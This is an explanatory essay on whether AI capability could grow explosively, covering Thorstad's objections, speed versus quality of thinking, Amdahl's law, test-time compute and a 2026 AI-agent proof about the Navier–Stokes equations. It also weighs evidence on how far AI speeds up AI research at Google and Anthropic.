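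The philosopher David Thorstad thinks it probably isn't. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that AI could come close to the human level. He objects to the idea that its growth would keep accelerating until machines were thousands of times more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18, though Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration. A famous 1960 model of world population made a similar prediction, that the number of people would be infinite by 2026. Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow:

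- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s it produced less than one, after adjusting for inflation.
- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, it can become at most ten times faster.
- Physical limits get in the way. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
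- Results grow more slowly than the resources behind them. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

Chalmers defended steady improvement by arguing that a small difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed ("a computer and nothing of importance", respectively). Thorstad replies that this is one example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It is also unclear whether the difference in design ability was small, or whether Turing's machines could design anything themselves.

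Replacing intelligence with programming ability doesn't avoid the objections to growth, which apply just as well to both. But how results compare with resources depends on the choice of units. Chess players' strength is usually measured in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A steady rise of 400 points a decade is linear in Elo but multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about ten every decade. Thorstad asks defenders of an intelligence explosion for a measure that shows exponential growth, and the odds of winning would be one. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence, so it is hard for either side to base its argument on the shape of the growth curve.

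A more useful question is whether machines would improve faster than the problems got harder. Suppose each doubling of G makes research twice as fast. If the next doubling needs three times as much research as the last, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows. If it needs only one and a half times as much, it takes three-quarters as long, and progress speeds up. Thorstad's examples show that research does get harder, and that industries have often kept progressing by adding researchers. They don't show whether progress would speed up or slow down once machines were doing the research.

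Whether abilities improve together matters most when there are bottlenecks. Suppose that half the time in AI research goes to programming and half to judging which experiments are worth running. If machines did the programming almost instantly but judged experiments no faster, research would go only about twice as fast. If one property governed both abilities, raising it would improve both; otherwise, someone would have to find a separate way to improve judgement.

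## What would faster thinking add?

A machine could get ahead of people by having the same ideas sooner. Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence. Speed is how fast a mind works through the same steps, and quality is what it can work out in a given number of steps. Someone whose brain ran twice as fast would finish a crossword in half the time but get stuck on the same clues.

Speed can make up for a worse method, but how much speed it takes depends on the problem. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million names by reading from the top takes about 500,000 looks on average. Opening the list in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the name and repeating this takes about 20. Someone who reads from the top would have to work 25,000 times faster to keep up. With a billion names, they would have to work about 17 million times faster.

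### The speed explosion

Good's intelligence explosion comes from machines that design better machines. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a similar process that needs only faster ones. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems as good as human engineers take over the design work. The first doubling takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is

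2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which their speed would be infinite.

Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. But a speed explosion would make an intelligence explosion much faster. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold rise in intelligence takes 49 generations, or 98 years at two years each. If each generation also ran twice as fast as the one before, all 49 would take less than four years.

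Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the limit. A more immediate problem is that some of the work takes the same time however fast the designers think. Suppose that design takes 21 of the first 24 months and making the chips takes the other three. Ten doublings would then take six years instead of just under four. Every later doubling would still take at least three months, so speed would grow extremely fast but never become infinite.

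Delays like these differ between kinds of progress. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. Better software can run on the chips a company already has, but a better chip has to be manufactured first, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

A speed explosion might be hard to notice for the minds that are speeding up. Genewein and colleagues describe a scenario of Hutter's in which digital minds live in a virtual world that speeds up with them. They might notice only that the physical world seemed to slow down. By their own clocks, they would solve problems no faster than before.

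### Vinge's dog and Deutsch's universal minds

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A human mind running a million times faster would do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. Bostrom argues that any of the three could eventually build the other two, so the differences between them may matter mainly at the start.

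In a 1993 essay, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that speed alone would be enough. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Presumably it wouldn't. Even with plenty of time to look at books, the dog would never learn to read them. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

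The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people are already past the last barrier of this kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that a universal computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, and that people are universal in a similar way because they can understand anything that can be explained. On this view, another mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with computers and notebooks. Some people with similar views would call future machines "super-equipped" instead of superintelligent, because the machines would do more of what people can already do, not something new in kind.

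Vinge's dog is consistent with Deutsch's argument, because Deutsch doesn't think dogs are universal. He denies that there could be another step like the one from dogs to people. His argument, like Hassabis's reply to LeCun, is strongest for minds with unlimited time. It shows much less about what anyone can do in practice. With enough paper, a person could run a language model with 7 billion parameters by hand, but each word or word fragment would take about 14 billion multiplications and additions. At ten seconds each, that would take about 4,400 years. The person also wouldn't need to understand any of the model's output, so being able to carry out a computation is not the same as being able to have the idea.

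Deutsch would answer that he means understanding, not blind calculation. But an explanation can still be too long to follow. Suppose a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million lines. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line without a break would need more than five years to read it. It might be possible to shorten or summarise the proof, but universality doesn't guarantee that a short version exists.

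Deutsch also sees no reason to single out AI as a revolutionary technology, since "we already have billions of humans". A reply in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* is that speed, copying and the ability to coordinate goals would be transformative on their own. This seems right, because a medical school takes years to train each surgeon, while a company that has trained one digital surgeon can copy it. Machines could do most of the world's thinking even if Deutsch is right that they will never think in ways that humans can't.

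### Are quicker people more intelligent?

People with faster reactions tend to score higher on intelligence tests. In 2001 Deary, Der and Ford reported results from about 900 Scots in their mid-fifties. The time they took to press a single button when a signal appeared correlated at −0.31 with their scores on a test of general intelligence. When they had to choose between four buttons, the correlation was −0.49. The correlations are negative because shorter times went with higher scores.

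Another measure, inspection time, lets people take as long as they like to answer, so it doesn't depend on how fast they can move their fingers. A screen flashes two vertical lines of different lengths and then covers them with a pattern. Inspection time is the shortest flash after which a person can reliably pick out the longer line. A meta-analysis by Grudnik and Kranzler, also from 2001, found an average correlation with IQ of −0.30, or −0.51 after correcting for measurement error and for samples with a narrow range of ability. Speed on such simple tasks is therefore associated with roughly a tenth to a quarter of the variance in test scores.

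Quick processing might cause higher intelligence test scores, or something else might cause both. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, tested this by giving people nicotine patches in a double-blind experiment. Nicotine shortened reaction times on a task in which people memorise a short list and then judge whether a new item was on it. It also brought forward the P3, an electrical wave that the brain produces about a third of a second after it registers something of interest. But the participants did no better on an intelligence test. Schubert and colleagues suggest that structural properties of the brain affect both speed and intelligence, and that neither produces the other.

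Earlier experiments were more encouraging. *Effects of nicotine on perceptual speed* (Stough, Mangan and colleagues, 1995) found that people had shorter inspection times after smoking a cigarette than after pretending to smoke or doing nothing. In *Smoking and Raven IQ*, people scored higher on a hard version of Raven's pattern puzzles in a session where they smoked. However, people know whether they are smoking, so their expectations could have affected the results. Any regular smokers may also have done worse without a cigarette because of withdrawal, so the patch experiment is better evidence.

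It doesn't settle the matter, because the expected effect is small. Suppose nicotine makes people faster by 0.3 standard deviations. Even if speed were a direct cause of intelligence, with an effect as large as the highest of these correlations, IQ would rise by only 0.3 × 0.5 × 15, or about two points. An experiment would need many participants to detect that. A dose of nicotine also can't show whether being quick for twenty years helps a child learn more, as the mutualism model would allow.

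The bigger limitation in applying these correlations to machines is that adults' reaction times rarely differ by more than a factor of two or three. Even if we understood the correlations perfectly, we could infer little from them about a mind that ran a thousand times faster than ours.

### How much does longer thinking help a machine?

Researchers can change a machine's thinking time while keeping everything else the same. Game programs play much better with more time. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind described in 2017, combined a neural network that suggests moves with a search through possible continuations. When the network played its first choice without any search, it had a rating of 3,055 Elo points. With a few seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185. That gap of 2,130 points means odds of about 200,000 to one in favour of the version that searches.

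Longer thinking can also make up for less training. In 2021 the researcher Andy Jones trained programs of many sizes to play the board game Hex, and found that ten times as much compute in training could replace about fifteen times as much during play. A developer can therefore train a program more so that it plays quickly, or train it less and let it think for longer.

Reasoning models bring the same choice to language, since they can try one approach, abandon it and try another before answering. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7 per cent of a set of Chollet's ARC puzzles, and 87.5 per cent when OpenAI allowed it 172 times as much compute. The extra thinking roughly halved the failures but was very expensive. In 2025 a Google model with extended thinking reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math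 capabilities* examined the public version and found it better than earlier models at precise calculation and at using background knowledge, but with limited creativity.

Repeated attempts explain part of the gain. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 63 per cent for 100 attempts and over 99 per cent for 500. But this helps only if there is a way to pick out the right answer. In Go the rules determine who has won, and in mathematics a program like Lean can check a proof. Without such a check, the answer might be chosen by majority vote, which can be less accurate than a single attempt. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same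 wrong answer the other 60, a vote among 101 attempts will be right only about 2 per cent of the time.

More attempts also don't help if each has no chance of success, as with Vinge's dog. Gemini 4 Carbon is a less extreme case. On Humanity's First Exam, greater reasoning effort nearly eliminated its failures in mathematics but hardly improved its performance in vision. If a model misreads a picture, reasoning for longer may not correct the mistake.

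Missing knowledge causes similar trouble. Google DeepMind (2026) writes that models often have only a superficial understanding of advanced mathematics because there is so little text about it to learn from. Its research agent, Aletheia, therefore searches the web as well as thinking for longer. It also has a separate component that looks for flaws in each solution, and it can report that it failed, which saved the mathematicians who used it from reading bad proofs. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* reports impressive results in mathematics and computer science, "where breakthroughs can rest on reasoning alone". In most other sciences, more thinking produces more ideas, but somebody still has to test them.

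### Deadlines turn speed into ability

Suppose two minds solve a problem through the same 6,000 steps. One takes ten steps a minute and needs ten hours, while the other takes a hundred a minute and needs one. With no time limit, they do equally well. In a three-hour exam, only the faster one solves the problem, and an examiner who saw only the answers would conclude that it was more able. Making a mind ten times faster has the same effect on its results as giving it ten times as long.

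Almost every real task has a deadline. A driver has to brake in time, and a doctor has to find the right treatment before the patient dies. Human lifespan is a deadline too. Forty years of work at 2,000 hours a year come to 80,000 hours, so nobody can finish a line of thought that would take them 800,000 hours by themselves. People get around this limit by passing on unfinished work, but each successor has to spend years learning what the last one knew. A mind that thought a hundred times faster would finish the same line of thought in 8,000 hours, or 11 months without a break.

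This makes Chalmers's distinction harder to apply, because he also proposes to measure intelligence entirely by behaviour. What a system does within an hour depends on both its speed and the quality of its thinking. To separate the two, we have to compare systems with no time limit or after the same number of steps. Legg and Hutter's formula sets no time limit, because every environment waits for the agent's next action. Genewein and colleagues make speed part of their definition, since they expect a superintelligence to beat their tens of thousands of experts and to finish in a tenth of the time or less.

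### Steps that do not speed up

Most projects combine thinking with things that take as long as they take. Cells have to grow, concrete has to set, and a five-year study of a drug lasts five years. If thinking takes up a share p of a project and becomes s times faster, the new duration, as a fraction of the old one, is (1 − p) + p/s. The whole project therefore becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

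Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up 80 per cent of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of its original time, which makes it about 4.8 times faster.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
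| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

In the 80 per cent case, the first tenfold increase in speed provides most of the gain, and going beyond a hundredfold adds almost nothing. Only projects that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics, get the full benefit.

Better thinking can also shorten the slow part by making some of it unnecessary. Suppose the remaining 20 per cent of the project is a series of 20 experiments, and a scientist with better judgement could get the same result from five. If thinking were also 100 times faster, the project would take 0.008 + 0.05 = 0.058 of the original time, making it 17 times faster instead of 4.8.

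Faster thinking can provide some of this improvement. A team that thinks a hundred times faster could think ten times as much about each stage of the project and still finish thinking in a tenth of the time. If the extra thought eliminated half of the experiments, the project would take 0.08 + 0.1 = 0.18 of the original time, making it 5.6 times faster. Whether extra thought would eliminate that many experiments depends on the field. Researchers can rule out a badly designed experiment by thinking about it, but they can't work out how a new drug affects the liver if nobody has the data.

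### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI provided an example of fast mathematical work in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours.

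Multiplying the two figures gives 880,000 hours, or 100 years of continuous work by one agent. This is probably too high, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the run. The agents produced about 130 billion words and word fragments while working on Navier–Stokes. Reading all of that at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take a person more than 700 years.

The agents worked side by side, though, and produced an average of about 13 million words or word fragments each, so this was not one mind doing a century of thinking in four days. The chain of reasoning that led to the proof, with each step depending on the one before, had to fit into 88 hours. If the problem had needed a chain ten times as long, OpenAI would have needed faster agents or more time, and adding agents would not have helped. The result is therefore closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence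 than to his speed superintelligence.

The model's quality probably mattered too. OpenAI describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time, and switched the agents to a further trained version partway through. Nearly 100 agents had already settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. That is only about 5,000 agent-hours, or seven months for a single agent. Running GPT-6 Astra with the same 10,000 agents for 88 hours would show how much the better model contributed, but OpenAI has not reported such a comparison.

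People also steered the work. OpenAI's researchers set different groups of agents to prove or disprove the statement, moved resources to Navier–Stokes after seeing the Euler result, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. They began the work because of a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was actually about Levent Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a version of the Euler problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute over credit that followed, which is partly about whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

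After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. If the search had been 100 times faster and the checking no faster, the total would have fallen from 105 hours to about 18, a factor of 5.9, and checking would have taken up nearly all of that time. A model did most of the checking, so faster models could speed that up too, but they couldn't speed up the biological experiments needed to test a new theory of ageing.

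Money also limits this kind of thinking for now. Axios reported that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion words and fragments from all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $1,600 after six years.

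### Is AI speeding up Google's research?

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development, although AI research involves so much thinking and programming that we might expect AI to speed it up more than most work. AI had automated some parts of the work, and people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

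Amdahl's law shows how both findings can be true. If writing code takes up 30 per cent of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.4 times faster. If training runs and safety tests take up six months of a nine-month release cycle, researchers who did everything else instantly would still release a new model only every six months.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview the following month. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he said a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities was recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This help could be a major factor without having a large effect on the overall pace if problems are also getting harder. The pace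 may also have changed since the company gathered its evidence for the October report. Executives have commercial reasons to stress rapid progress, so the October report deserves more weight, at least for the period it covers.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. The evaluation group METR studied the same question at a rival company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. It would help if companies published how many weeks each stage of a new model took, from the first experiments to the final safety tests. If one stage hardly shortened from one model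 to the next while the others did, that would show where faster thinking had stopped helping.
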